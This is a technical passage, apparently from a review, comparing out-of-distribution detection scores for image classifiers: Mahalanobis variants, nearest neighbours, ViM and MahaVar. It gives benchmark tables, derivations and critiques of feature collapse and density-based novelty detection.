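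The difficulty is the number of parameters. A covariance matrix has $d(d+1)/2$ free entries, so with 1,024 features, a single matrix shared by 1,000 classes has 524,800. Giving each class its own matrix raises the count to 524.8 million, and using three Gaussians per class raises it to nearly 1.6 billion. ImageNet has about 1,280 training photographs per class, just enough to make a class's matrix invertible but far too few to make it accurate. If the true variance were 1 in every direction, the smallest variance estimated from 1,280 examples would be about 0.011, so the inverse would weight that direction some 90 times too heavily. With three Gaussians per class, each would have about 430 photographs, too few to make its covariance matrix invertible.

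Ahuja and colleagues worked with ten classes and first reduced the number of feature dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. Retaining 99.5% of the variance removed up to 90% of the dimensions. The table gives the AUROC for networks trained on CIFAR-10, using features from the last block of layers.

| Network and novel images | Shared covariance | Separate covariances | Mixture |
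|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, house numbers | 90.0% | 93.1% | 94.2% |
| ResNet, LSUN scenes | 79.8% | 80.8% | 78.2% |
| DenseNet, house numbers | 77.2% | 75.2% | 76.7% |
| DenseNet, LSUN scenes | 64.8% | 69.9% | 69.5% |

The gains are modest, and in one row the shared covariance scores higher. Two blocks earlier in the DenseNet, the AUROC on house numbers rose from 51.1% to 78.1% with either alternative. The richer models therefore helped most in layers that most detectors no longer use. The mixture rarely improved much on separate covariances, and the two had identical scores in several tests, perhaps because the criterion had selected one Gaussian per class.

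Li, Zhou and colleagues, in *Hierarchical Visual Categories Modeling*, train the network to suit a richer model. They expand the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50 to 8,192 numbers, split these into 32 groups of 256, and fit a Gaussian to every group in every class. That takes about 1.05 million covariance entries per class, compared with 33.6 million for a full matrix. If $a_i$ is the vector for group $i$, the novelty score is

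$$\min_c \sum_{i=1}^{32} w_{c,i}\,(a_i-\mu_{c,i})^\top\Sigma_{c,i}^{-1}(a_i-\mu_{c,i})$$

where the weights $w_{c,i}$ are learned. Li and colleagues describe this as a mixture, but adding up distances gives the same score as a single Gaussian per class whose groups are uncorrelated. It cannot represent a class that forms two separate clusters.

On 100 ImageNet classes, their method had an average FPR95 of 22.0%, against 78.3% for the Mahalanobis detector on an ordinary ResNet-50, though it did worse on photographs of textures (29.2% against 20.0%). Their network also had a different training objective and classified better, so the comparison doesn't show how much the extra Gaussians contributed. Two of their other tests are more informative. Going from 8 groups to 32 lowered the FPR95 only from 24.4% to 22.0%. Replacing the Mahalanobis distance with the angle to the class mean raised it to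 66.4%, so the covariance evidently matters even in features trained for the purpose.

### Distance to the nearest training examples

Sun and colleagues drop the fitted distribution altogether. They divide each feature vector by its length, $z(x) = f(x)/\|f(x)\|$, and store the results for the whole training set. The novelty score of an input is the distance to its $k$-th nearest stored vector:

$$r_k(x) = \|z(x) - z_{(k)}\|$$

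They set $k$ to 50 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet. The method assumes that familiar inputs have many training examples nearby and novel ones do not, and that ordinary distance, which counts every feature equally, is the right way to measure nearness. The shape of a class doesn't matter, so in the earlier example of classes that lie in two narrow bands, the score would be high in the gap between them.

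On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the nearest-neighbour method had an average FPR95 of 54.7%, compared with 87.4% for the Mahalanobis detector. With a Vision Transformer, it did better on all four novel sets, for example 7.3% against 17.6% on iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals). The CIFAR-10 results were more mixed. The nearest-neighbour method had a lower average, 29.2% against 37.9%, and did much better on scenes, but it wrongly accepted 28.0% of house numbers, against 9.2% for the Mahalanobis detector.

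Dividing each feature vector by its length was essential to the nearest-neighbour method, whose FPR95 on ImageNet was 61 points higher without this step. Familiar inputs tend to have longer feature vectors than novel ones, and long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions. *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) compared nearest neighbours with Gaussian fits to both ordinary and normalised features. Averaged over three ImageNet networks, the AUROC was 80.2% for the ordinary Mahalanobis score, 83.4% for nearest neighbours, and 87.8% for the Mahalanobis score on normalised features, which Müller and Hein recommend. The order was the same on CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-10 nearest neighbours beat the normalised Mahalanobis score by one point. Much of the nearest-neighbour method's apparent advantage over Gaussians may therefore have come from normalising the features.

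High dimensions are another problem. Ghosal, Sun and Li (2024), in *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, imagine 50,000 points spread evenly through a cube with 2,048 dimensions. A smaller cube that captures the ten nearest neighbours of a point needs sides 99.6% as long as the whole, so "nearest" means almost nothing. They also prove that the gap in estimated density between familiar and novel inputs can fall short of the true gap by an error of order

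$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^{1/m} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

where $m$ is the number of features and $N$ the number of training examples. The first term approaches 1 as $m$ grows. Real features occupy far fewer dimensions than they nominally have, which is presumably why the method works at all. Ghosal and colleagues' remedy is to train the network so that each class's logit uses only the features that contribute most to it. On CIFAR-100 this lowered the FPR95 from 47.2% to 31.3%, against 56.9% for the Mahalanobis detector. It also requires retraining, which the original method avoided.

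### The part of the features outside the main subspace

Virtual-logit matching (ViM), which Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, introduced, combines the features with the classifier's own output. Familiar features mostly vary along a limited number of directions. ViM finds the $D$ directions that account for most of the training features' size, after moving the origin so that the logits need no constants, and treats them as the main subspace. For a network with 2,048 features, $D$ is 1,000. If the columns of $R$ are the remaining directions, $\|R^\top f\|$ is the length of the part that the main subspace leaves out, called the residual. The score is

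$$\alpha\,\|R^\top f(x)\| - \log\sum_c e^{l_c(x)}$$

where $l_c$ are the logits. The constant $\alpha$ is the average largest logit on the training data divided by the average residual, which puts the two parts on the same scale. Ranking inputs by this score is equivalent to adding a "none of these" class to the softmax, with $\alpha\|R^\top f\|$ as its logit, and using that class's probability.

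ViM assumes that familiar features lie close to a flat subspace, that all directions outside it are equally informative, and that the logits are enough to judge familiarity within it. The earlier two-dimensional example shows a case where this works and one where it fails. If the horizontal direction is the main subspace and the logits are $\pm2(f_1-2)$, then $\alpha$ is about 25. The point $(0,1)$, which softmax confidence missed, scores about 21, well above the −4 at either class mean. But $(10,0)$, far beyond the second class, scores −16, so ViM rates it as more familiar than either class mean, even though its Mahalanobis score is 36.

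Wang and colleagues compared ViM with the plain Mahalanobis score on six ImageNet networks, averaging over four sets of novel images. ViM had the higher AUROC on all six, by 4.3 points on a BiT ResNet (90.9% against 86.6%) and about two on a Swin Transformer, but only 0.2 on a Vision Transformer. With the BiT network, ViM did best on textures, at 98.9%. On iNaturalist it reached 89.3%, behind two methods that use the network's outputs. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the iNaturalist photographs had the smallest residuals of the four sets, averaging 4.65 compared with 8.16 for textures.

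### Distances to every class

Kim and Yoon keep the shared covariance but use more of what it provides. The Mahalanobis score discards every distance except the smallest. They noticed that a familiar input is close to one class mean and far from all the others, while a novel input is often moderately far from all of them. Their score, MahaVar, therefore subtracts the variance of the distances across classes. With $d_c$ for the squared Mahalanobis distance to class $c$, computed on normalised features, it is

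$$\min_c d_c(x) - \alpha\,\mathrm{Var}_c\,[d_c(x)]$$

The justification assumes a loose form of neural collapse, in which classes are compact and their means are equally far apart. If an input lies on one of $C$ class means and its squared distance to every other mean is $K^2$, the variance of its squared distances is $K^4(C-1)/C^2$. An input at the same distance from every mean has a variance of zero. Kim and Yoon prove, for ordinary distances, that familiar inputs have the higher variance if novel ones are nearly perpendicular to every class mean. With 1,000 classes, this condition requires a cosine below about 0.03, which many near-novel inputs would surely violate. They also prove a version without that condition, but it assumes that familiar features always lie in the span of the class means.

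Class means can be equally far apart only if there are at least $C-1$ features. ImageNet's 1,000 classes therefore require 999, but the Vision Transformer tested has 768. Accordingly, the variance term raised its AUROC by only 0.3 points, compared with 1.2 on both a ResNet-50 and a Swin Transformer.

The variance and the normalisation seem to correct much the same weakness. The ordinary Mahalanobis score reached 80.2%. Adding the variance raised this to 86.8%, normalising raised it to 87.8%, and doing both raised it to 88.6%. The variance alone reached 59.9%. Kim and Yoon had to choose $\alpha$ using a set of novel images, a mild form of the tuning problem that affected the 2018 detector. A version that uses a ratio instead of a difference needs no $\alpha$ and did about as well on the one network for which they report it.

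### Memory and time

The memory and computation each method needs depend on what it stores. These figures assume 1,000 classes, 1,024 features, the ImageNet training set and four bytes per number. The computation figures count the multiplications needed after the network has computed the features.

| Method | Memory | Multiplications per input |
|---|---|---|
| Shared covariance, or MahaVar | 6 MB | 2 million |
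| Separate covariances | 2.1 GB | 1 billion |
| Nearest neighbours, all examples | 5.2 GB | 1.3 billion |
| Nearest neighbours, 1% of examples | 52 MB | 13 million |
| ViM | 2 MB | 0.5 million |

A shared covariance takes less computation than separate ones because a single transformation of the features turns every Mahalanobis distance into a Euclidean distance, whereas separate covariances require one for each class.

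Measured times depend heavily on the software. Sun and colleagues used a library built for fast neighbour search, and their nearest-neighbour detector took 10.3 milliseconds per image with all the training examples. With a random 1% of them, it took 7.0 milliseconds, no longer than softmax confidence, and the FPR95 was no worse. Their Mahalanobis detector took 35.8 milliseconds, far more than the arithmetic requires. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, however, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) list nearest neighbours among the methods that can slow detection by orders of magnitude. They add that storing the features of individual training examples exposes those examples to privacy attacks, a risk that class averages largely avoid.

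### Which score leads where

Each paper so far argued for its own method. Zhang and colleagues had less stake in the results, and tested about 40 methods under the same rules, with separate novel images for tuning. The table gives AUROCs for ResNets on near and far novelty. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near / far | ImageNet-200, near / far | ImageNet, near / far |
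|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 88.0% / 90.7% | 83.3% / 90.1% | 76.0% / 85.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2% / 89.7% | 61.9% / 74.7% | 55.4% / 74.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8% / 92.2% | 82.6% / 88.1% | 77.0% / 86.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6% / 93.0% | 81.6% / 93.2% | 71.1% / 90.2% |
| ViM | 88.7% / 93.5% | 78.7% / 91.3% | 72.1% / 92.7% |

The plain Mahalanobis score comes last in every column. Nearest neighbours and ViM are clearly better at detecting far novelty, but on ImageNet's near novelty both do worse than softmax confidence. The relative Mahalanobis score, which still uses a shared covariance, does best there. Zhang and colleagues found no method that did best everywhere.

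Those results are from 2023 and do not include normalised features. Kim and Yoon ran the same benchmark in 2026, averaging over a ResNet-50, a Swin Transformer and a Vision Transformer. MahaVar is their own method, but they had no obvious reason to favour any of the other rows over the rest.

| Score | SSB-Hard (near) | NINCO (near) | iNaturalist (far) | Textures (far) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 64.5% | 78.0% | 84.9% | 89.1% |
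| Nearest neighbours | 66.3% | 81.0% | 88.8% | 92.4% |
| ViM | 69.6% | 82.6% | 93.3% | 92.4% |
| Mahalanobis, normalised | 71.5% | 85.6% | 95.7% | 93.2% |
| MahaVar | 73.0% | 86.9% | 96.8% | 93.1% |

On all four sets, the normalised Gaussian fit beat both methods meant to replace it. Methods that prune or rescale the features before computing the logits did slightly better than MahaVar, but only on the ResNet-50. One of them, ASH-S, had an AUROC of 23% on each of the two transformers, far below chance.

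*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) is a broader study that varied the networks and their training as well as the scores. It tested 22 scores, mostly on small images, and sorted the novel sets into near, mid and far. For each setting, it used rank tests to find the scores that were statistically indistinguishable from the best. The 22 scores included NNGuide, which weights a logit score by similarity to nearby training examples, but not plain nearest neighbours.

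With VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, scores based on logits did best on near novelty, while NNGuide and scores that measure the distance to decision boundaries did better on far novelty. With a fine-tuned Vision Transformer, ViM and the residual alone were among the best scores on far novelty, and no family of scores dominated on near novelty. The plain Mahalanobis score was rarely among the best, although it was for some far novelty when the network had been trained with an option to abstain. Normalising improved it in 93% of comparisons on VGG-13 and 61% on the transformer, but seldom enough to put it among the best. On ImageNet, however, the normalised version was the best score in 34% of comparisons, more than any other score, while the plain version was best in 6%.

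Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also found that discarding the low-variance directions before computing the Mahalanobis score improved it in 50 of 64 comparisons on convolutional networks. ViM relies on these directions, and Wang and colleagues found it effective on several convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, so whether the directions carry signal or noise evidently varies.

If the best score depends on the network, one might be able to choose it by examining the network. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained a predictor that uses only measurements of neural collapse and recommends about eight of the 22 scores. They fitted it on VGG-13 networks, tested it on ResNet-18s, and measured how far the best recommended score fell short of the best of all 22. The shortfall was 36% smaller than for random lists of the same size on near novelty and 65% smaller on far novelty. On 47 ImageNet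 networks, the recommendations were about as good as random ones.

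## The view that a classifier's features leave out what marks an input as novel

The Gaussian fit and most of its rivals compute their scores from the same features, so none of them can detect a difference that the features do not record. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the search for a better score is therefore largely misdirected. A distance in feature space shows whether an input has unusual features, but people want to know whether it comes from a different source than the training data. A network that has learned only to separate the training classes may not have kept the information needed to determine this. Li and colleagues call detection with such networks "a wholly misspecified enterprise, with no easy fix".

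For example, an 18-layer ResNet trained on three of the CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and lorries) classified 95% of test images correctly. But when it was given pictures of dogs, the Mahalanobis score detected them as novel with an AUROC of only 53.7%, barely above chance. Separating cats from vehicles does not require features that distinguish cats from dogs, so this looks like feature collapse arising from ordinary training.

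Li and colleagues' demonstration is not quite conclusive, because their plot shows the dogs overlapping with the cats only in the two directions along which the features vary most, and there are hundreds of others. A low AUROC could also mean that the features do distinguish dogs from cats but the score gives too much weight to directions that don't.

### Missing information and misweighted information

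They separated these two causes in networks trained on ImageNet. First they trained a linear classifier to tell the features of familiar images from those of novel ones, using examples of both. They call it an oracle because a real detector has no novel examples to train on. They attribute the oracle's errors to features that do not differ between familiar and novel images. One test used ImageNet-OOD, a set of ImageNet-21k photographs whose classes do not overlap with the 1,000 familiar ones. Even with the largest network they tried, a Vision Transformer pretrained on an internet-scale collection, the oracle's AUROC was more than five points short of perfect.

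A linear classifier divides feature space with one flat boundary, so it can miss novel inputs that lie in a gap between several classes. A distance-based method might detect them. Li and colleagues therefore go too far in calling this error irreducible for any method that uses the features.

Next they measured how much using the wrong directions hurts the Mahalanobis score. They applied principal component analysis to the features of familiar and novel inputs together, kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the best result, and computed the score from those alone. This raised the AUROC by more than ten points on average across four networks. For the two Vision Transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle, so their features already contained most of the useful information, but the original score obscured it.

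Selecting directions this way only works if the novel images are already available. Directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD made the score worse on textures and iNaturalist. This is consistent with Fort and colleagues' success with a few labelled novel images.

*MOOD* (2026) found both kinds of failure in networks that predict the properties of materials. In three of its five tasks, a classifier trained on the features of familiar and novel inputs scored between 49.4% and 50.0%, so the features apparently contained nothing a detector could use. In the other two, the classifier scored about 60%, roughly eight points above the average detector.

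Giving the classifier an extra class for "anything else" does not reliably solve the problem. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It put bottles and cans in the extra class but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which resemble the familiar classes more. More accurate classifiers are also not always better at detecting novel inputs. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 ResNet-50s trained in different ways. Averaged over 21 detectors, detection improved with classification accuracy up to a point and then declined.

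Some apparent detection failures come from errors in the test data. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports that one near-novelty benchmark included a training class among its "novel" images. Removing that class raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%. The paper presents its other findings as further support for Li and colleagues' argument.

### Networks trained on a single domain

If every training image is a microscope slide of tissue, knowing that an image is a slide does not help to classify it, so we can expect the classifier's features to leave that information out. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) report in *Domain Feature Collapse* that networks trained on medical images had a false positive rate of 53% on handwritten digits, even though digits look nothing like tissue.

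Their first explanation was a proof about an idealised training objective, which rewards information about the label and penalises all information about the input. Information about the domain adds to the penalty without helping to predict the label, so the best features contain none of it. Ordinary training does not minimise that objective, and they accept that real networks may lose only part of this information.

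Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, replaced this with a measurable condition. In a linear example, an input is $x = ya + s$, where the label $y$ is 1 or −1, $a$ is the direction that separates the classes, and $s$ is unrelated to the label. The features are $Ax$, and training penalises large entries in $A$. Any part of $A$ that responds to directions other than $a$ increases the penalty without improving the predictions, so training removes it. An input displaced in one of those directions then gets almost the same features as a familiar one.

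For a deep network, they split the features $z$ into a part inside the subspace that separates the classes and a part outside it, $P_\perp z$. The condition is that the outside part is small, with $\mathbb E\|P_\perp z\|^2 \le \tau^2$, for novel inputs as well as familiar ones. If the two also differ by at most about $\varepsilon$ inside the subspace, the theorem bounds the difference between their nearest-neighbour scores:

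$$W_1\big(S_{\text{familiar}},\, S_{\text{novel}}\big) \le \varepsilon + 4\tau^2$$

Here $W_1$ is the average amount by which one set of scores would have to shift to match the other. When both terms are small, a threshold can separate the two groups cleanly only if the scores vary even less.

The last term is wrong as stated. Suppose each class has collapsed to a point, and every novel input lies outside the subspace, 0.1 from one of those points. Familiar inputs then score 0 and novel ones 0.1, but the bound allows a difference of only 0.04. The steps of the proof support a term proportional to $\tau$, which gives a weaker bound but the same qualitative conclusion.

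The Mahalanobis score magnifies small displacements in directions where familiar features hardly vary, but stabilising the covariance can largely undo this. If the variance in some direction is 0.0001, a displacement of 0.1 adds 100 to the score. People often add a constant $\lambda$ to every variance before inverting the covariance, and with $\lambda = 0.1$ the same displacement adds only about 0.1. In general, the outside part adds at most $\|P_\perp(z-\mu_c)\|^2/\lambda$, which is negligible if $\tau^2$ is much smaller than $\lambda$. This argument doesn't apply if $\lambda$ is very small and there are enough data to estimate the variances.

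Measurements by Yang and colleagues suggest that the signal is more often weak than absent. They split each of eight single-domain collections, including tissue slides, satellite images and photographs of food, into familiar and held-out classes five times. In 38 of the 40 splits, novel inputs had more energy outside the class subspace than familiar ones did. The Mahalanobis score was also the best of their eight scores on images from other domains, as one would expect if it magnified a faint signal.

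Their remedy restores the missing information during training. It uses DINOv2, a frozen network pretrained on varied images, as a teacher. They remove from its features the directions that separate the training classes, and train the classifier to predict both the label and what is left of the features. They discard the teacher after training, so detection takes no longer than before. The table gives false positive rates for a ResNet-50, averaged over the eight collections. These rates are the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of novel ones, which differs from the FPR95 used elsewhere.

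| Score | Other domains, before | Other domains, after | Held-out classes, before | Held-out classes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 25.6% | 13.9% | 70.1% | 59.1% |
| ViM | 26.4% | 15.7% | 70.1% | 60.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 35.0% | 22.7% | 70.3% | 68.4% |
| Softmax confidence | 51.3% | 42.2% | 73.0% | 66.7% |

Classification accuracy mostly stayed the same but fell 4.1 points on yoga poses. When the classifier was itself a DINOv2 network, the Mahalanobis score's gain on other domains shrank to less than a point, perhaps because the teacher provided little new information.

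The Mahalanobis score computed on the teacher's own features had a false positive rate of only 1.1% on other domains, but 81.2% on held-out classes. The teacher's features easily separate slides from satellite images, but they contain little information about which kinds of tissue the classifier has learned. Yang and colleagues' earlier paper handled this by first using the pretrained network to reject images from other domains, then using the classifier's features to check the rest. Both remedies use knowledge from outside the training set, which supports the claim that the classifier lacked it. Neither does well on held-out classes, which are a form of near novelty.

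### Why a perfect density would not be enough

Even when the features contain the necessary information, a low density is a doubtful sign of novelty. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, start from the principle that, given unlimited data, relabelling the coordinates should not change which inputs are anomalies. Density violates this. If an invertible function $g$ changes the coordinates, then

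$$p_{g(X)}(g(x)) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|\det \partial g/\partial x|}$$

so density falls wherever $g$ spreads points apart and rises wherever it squeezes them together.

Suppose the logarithm of a feature follows a standard normal distribution. On the logarithmic scale, the density is 0.399 at 0 and 0.054 at −2, so the second input looks much less typical. On the original scale, the same two inputs have feature values of 1 and 0.135, and the density is 0.399 at both, so they look equally typical.

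Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of coordinates can give every point any density one likes, within mild limits. They also prove that, in two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of a typical and an atypical point without changing the overall distribution. So even perfectly Gaussian features would not guarantee that novel inputs lie far from the means. Linear changes of coordinates do not affect the Mahalanobis distance, because the fitted covariance changes with them, but nonlinear changes do. Training is not designed to produce the worst coordinates, but using a network's features relies on the unstated assumption that training has produced good ones.

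Li and colleagues describe a case in which a worse density model is better at detecting novel inputs. Familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and novel ones have mean 2 and the same variance. Scoring inputs by the true familiar density gives an AUROC of about 85.5%, because values far below 0 also count as novel. Moving the model's mean far below 0 makes it fit the familiar data very poorly but raises the AUROC to 92.1%, the best possible.

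They found something similar in real features. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, they gradually replaced the fitted covariance with the identity matrix, which turns the Mahalanobis distance into ordinary Euclidean distance. Detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved, even though the fit to familiar data steadily worsened. But in the 2018 experiments on CIFAR-10, the covariance had improved detection. Whether it helps must depend on where the novel inputs lie.

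By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is novel depends on the ratio of its density among novel inputs to its density among familiar ones. A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. But Le Lan and Dinh point out that using this ratio requires specifying a distribution for novel inputs, which amounts to guessing what anomalies look like. The relative Mahalanobis score relies on such a guess.

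### Why near novelty defeats the plain score

Ren and colleagues proposed the relative score in 2021 after examining how the plain one fails when CIFAR-100 is familiar and CIFAR-10 is novel. They divided the distance to a class mean into contributions from separate directions:

$$M_c(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{\ell_j^2}{v_j}$$

where $\ell_j$ is the distance from the mean along direction $j$ and $v_j$ is the variance in that direction. The novel images were clearly further away in the 120 directions with the largest variance. In the rest, they were about as far away as familiar images.

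Those other directions make detection harder because the amount they add to the score varies from image to image. The Wide-ResNet in this experiment has 640 features, so 520 directions carry little signal. If the features were Gaussian, these directions would add an average of 520 to the score, with a standard deviation of about 32. That variation would often hide a real excess of 20 or 30 in the useful directions.

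Ren and colleagues simulated the effect with 1,024 features. Two familiar classes had means of −1 and 1 in the first feature, two novel classes had means of −3 and 3, and the other 1,023 features had the same distribution in all four classes. The standard deviation was 0.25, so the novel classes were eight standard deviations from the nearest familiar mean. That adds 64 to the squared distance, but the total has a standard deviation of about 45, and the AUROC was only 83.1%.

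### Deriving the relative score

The relative score compares two explanations of an input: that it belongs to class $c$, or that it comes from a background distribution, a single Gaussian with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$ fitted to the training features without their labels. The logarithm of the density ratio is

$$\log\frac{\mathcal N(f;\mu_c,\Sigma)}{\mathcal N(f;\mu_0,\Sigma_0)} = \tfrac12\big[M_0(x) - M_c(x)\big] + \tfrac12\log\frac{\det\Sigma_0}{\det\Sigma}$$

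where $M_0$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the background Gaussian. The last term is the same for every input, so ranking inputs by their best ratio over the classes is equivalent to ranking them by

$$R(x) = \min_c M_c(x) - M_0(x)$$

with high values indicating novelty. In the simulation, both Gaussians had nearly the same mean and variance in the 1,023 useless features, so their contributions cancelled and the AUROC rose to 100%.

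The cancellation is exact for the fitted Gaussians. The overall covariance $\Sigma_0$ equals the within-class covariance $\Sigma$ plus the covariance of the class means. Once the features are rescaled so that $\Sigma$ is the identity, the class means vary along at most $C-1$ directions, where $C$ is the number of classes. Every direction perpendicular to those contributes equally to the two distances, so its contribution cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

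For a network with ten classes and 512 features, the relative score therefore ignores at least 503 directions, the ones that cannot affect the Gaussian classifier's choice of class. The original argument for fitting Gaussians was that such directions reveal novelty that the softmax does not detect.

The earlier example with two features shows the drawback of this. The points $(0,1)$ and $(0,100)$ both have a relative score of −0.8, the same as the class mean below them, although the plain score of $(0,100)$ is 250,000. The relative score still detects $(10,0)$, which lies far beyond the second class and scores $36 - 12.8 = 23.2$, whereas the softmax is highly confident there.

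### Results on images, requests and bacteria

Ren and colleagues tested the score on three kinds of near novelty. The first test used the two CIFAR sets. The second used CLINC, a collection of user requests sorted by intent, where the novel requests fall outside the known intents. The third was to detect new bacteria from their DNA, with 60 novel classes. The table gives AUROCs. Networks without fine-tuning have no softmax for these classes.

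| Network | Familiar and novel data | Plain | Relative | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 74.9% | 81.0% | 80.1% |
| Trained from scratch | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 88.5% | 89.7% | 89.3% |
| Trained from scratch | bacteria | 53.1% | 69.0% | 66.5% |
| Vision Transformer, pretrained only | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 67.2% | 79.9% | – |
| BERT, pretrained only | requests | 75.5% | 92.0% | – |
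| BERT, pretrained only | bacteria | 48.5% | 60.4% | – |
| Vision Transformer, fine-tuned | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 93.1% | 92.3% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | requests | 97.9% | 97.6% | 97.0% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | bacteria | 55.9% | 72.0% | 72.0% |

(The paper also reports a pretrained ResNet, but gives identical figures for it before and after fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, which looks like a copying error.)

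The relative score helps most when the network has not been fine-tuned. Its advantage mostly disappears after fine-tuning, as expected if fine-tuning itself removes the distracting directions. The exception is bacteria, where the relative score improved along with classification accuracy and then levelled off, while the plain score peaked early. The relative score is therefore safer for people who have no novel examples to help them decide when to stop training.

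The gains over softmax confidence are small, and there is no gain on bacteria with the fine-tuned network. This makes sense if the subtraction leaves only the directions that matter for classification. The relative score mostly corrects a weakness of the plain score and adds little information beyond softmax confidence.

A simpler fix is to compute the plain score from only the highest-variance directions. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, this worked best with 76 directions, reaching 79.7%. The relative score did slightly better and doesn't require choosing the number of directions.

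Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, give a reason for choosing this background. They consider a mixture model with no fixed number of classes, so any input might be the first member of a new class. They assume the means of new classes come from the same Gaussian as those of existing classes. Under certain conditions, the relative score is close to the log odds that an input starts a new class, apart from constants and an error of at most the logarithm of the number of classes.

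One condition is that features vary much less within classes than overall, in every direction. This cannot hold when there are more features than classes, because the class means then coincide in some directions, and the two spreads are equal there. Linderman and colleagues nevertheless found a close match in experiments. Under their model, the score suits novel inputs such as a new breed of dog, which could reasonably be another draw from the distribution of breeds, rather than inputs such as a page of print, which could not.

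### Evidence that the unused directions reveal novelty

In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) reached almost the opposite conclusion a year before Ren and colleagues. They took a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and sorted the directions in its 512-dimensional feature space by variance. A classifier using only the nine directions with the highest variance was 94.1% accurate, matching one that used all 512. With only the other 503, accuracy fell to 20.5%.

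A single Gaussian fitted to those 503 directions, without class labels, still detected house numbers with an AUROC of 93.94%, compared with 93.92% for the ordinary Mahalanobis score on all the features. Kamoi and Kobayashi also split the ordinary score, this time sorting directions by variance within classes. The first nine directions alone gave an AUROC of 88.09%, and the rest gave 94.05%.

They concluded that people had misunderstood why the score works. Lee and colleagues had derived it from a classifier, but it seemed to succeed by using information of little value for classification. If so, combining it with a softmax-based detector such as ODIN should help. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tuned on house numbers, adding ODIN to the full 2018 detector raised its AUROC on TinyImageNet from 71.9% to 86.4%.

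The two accounts are compatible because they concern different kinds of novelty. House numbers look unlike anything in CIFAR-10, and the difference shows up in directions along which familiar images barely vary. CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles are similar to those in CIFAR-100, so they differ mainly in the directions that separate classes. Ren and colleagues confirmed this by testing the single Gaussian on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, where its AUROC was 52.9%, close to chance. Discarding the directions in which classes do not differ therefore removes noise when comparing CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10, but can remove the signal that identifies house numbers as novel.

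The division is less clear on larger benchmarks. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with ResNets, the relative score beat the plain one on far novelty too, and ViM, which relies heavily on low-variance directions, did better than both. But ViM measures the length of the feature vector's component in those directions without dividing by each direction's variance. The low-variance directions probably carried a useful signal, which the plain score obscured by magnifying the directions with the smallest variances, which are also the hardest to estimate. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that moving the covariance toward the identity improved detection, a result that *Decodable but Not Detectable* cites to support its own analysis.

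Recent methods still differ in which directions they keep. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* keeps the Mahalanobis distance but adjusts its covariance, which raised the average AUROC on near novelty from 68.8% to 79.8% for an 18-layer ResNet. The adjustment also improved the relative score. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) computes a Mahalanobis distance within only 16 directions for each class and ignores the rest of the feature vector, which ViM uses to detect novelty. With so few directions, each class can have its own covariance even on ImageNet. The method is meant for near novelty and for use alongside another detector.

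## Whether the features are Gaussian with a shared covariance

The Mahalanobis score assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian, with the same covariance for every class. Anyone with the training data can check this assumption on the same features used to fit the Gaussians. Müller and Hein did so for networks trained on ImageNet, to try to explain why the score works well on some networks and badly on others that are just as accurate.

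### What the assumption predicts about length

In high dimensions, a Gaussian makes a sharp prediction about the length of its vectors. If a class has mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the squared feature norm averages

$$\mathbb E\|f\|^2 = \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma) + \|\mu\|^2$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of the variances of all the features. Müller and Hein's lemma limits how often a squared norm can stray from this value. The probability of missing it by $\epsilon$ or more is at most the variance of the squared norm divided by $\epsilon^2$, and that variance simplifies to $2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2) + 4\mu^\top\Sigma\mu$.

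If 1,024 independent Gaussian features each have mean 0 and variance 1, their squared norm averages 1,024 with a standard deviation of about 45, so the norm is nearly always between 30 and 34. The range is narrow because the variation in individual features averages out over so many of them. Real features vary much more in some directions than in others, so their norm can vary more than this.

Müller and Hein drew random vectors from the Gaussians fitted to SwinV2-B's features and compared their norms with those of the actual training features. The simulated norms varied little within each class. The actual norms varied far more, both within and between classes, and had heavy tails, meaning that extreme values were much more common than in a Gaussian distribution.

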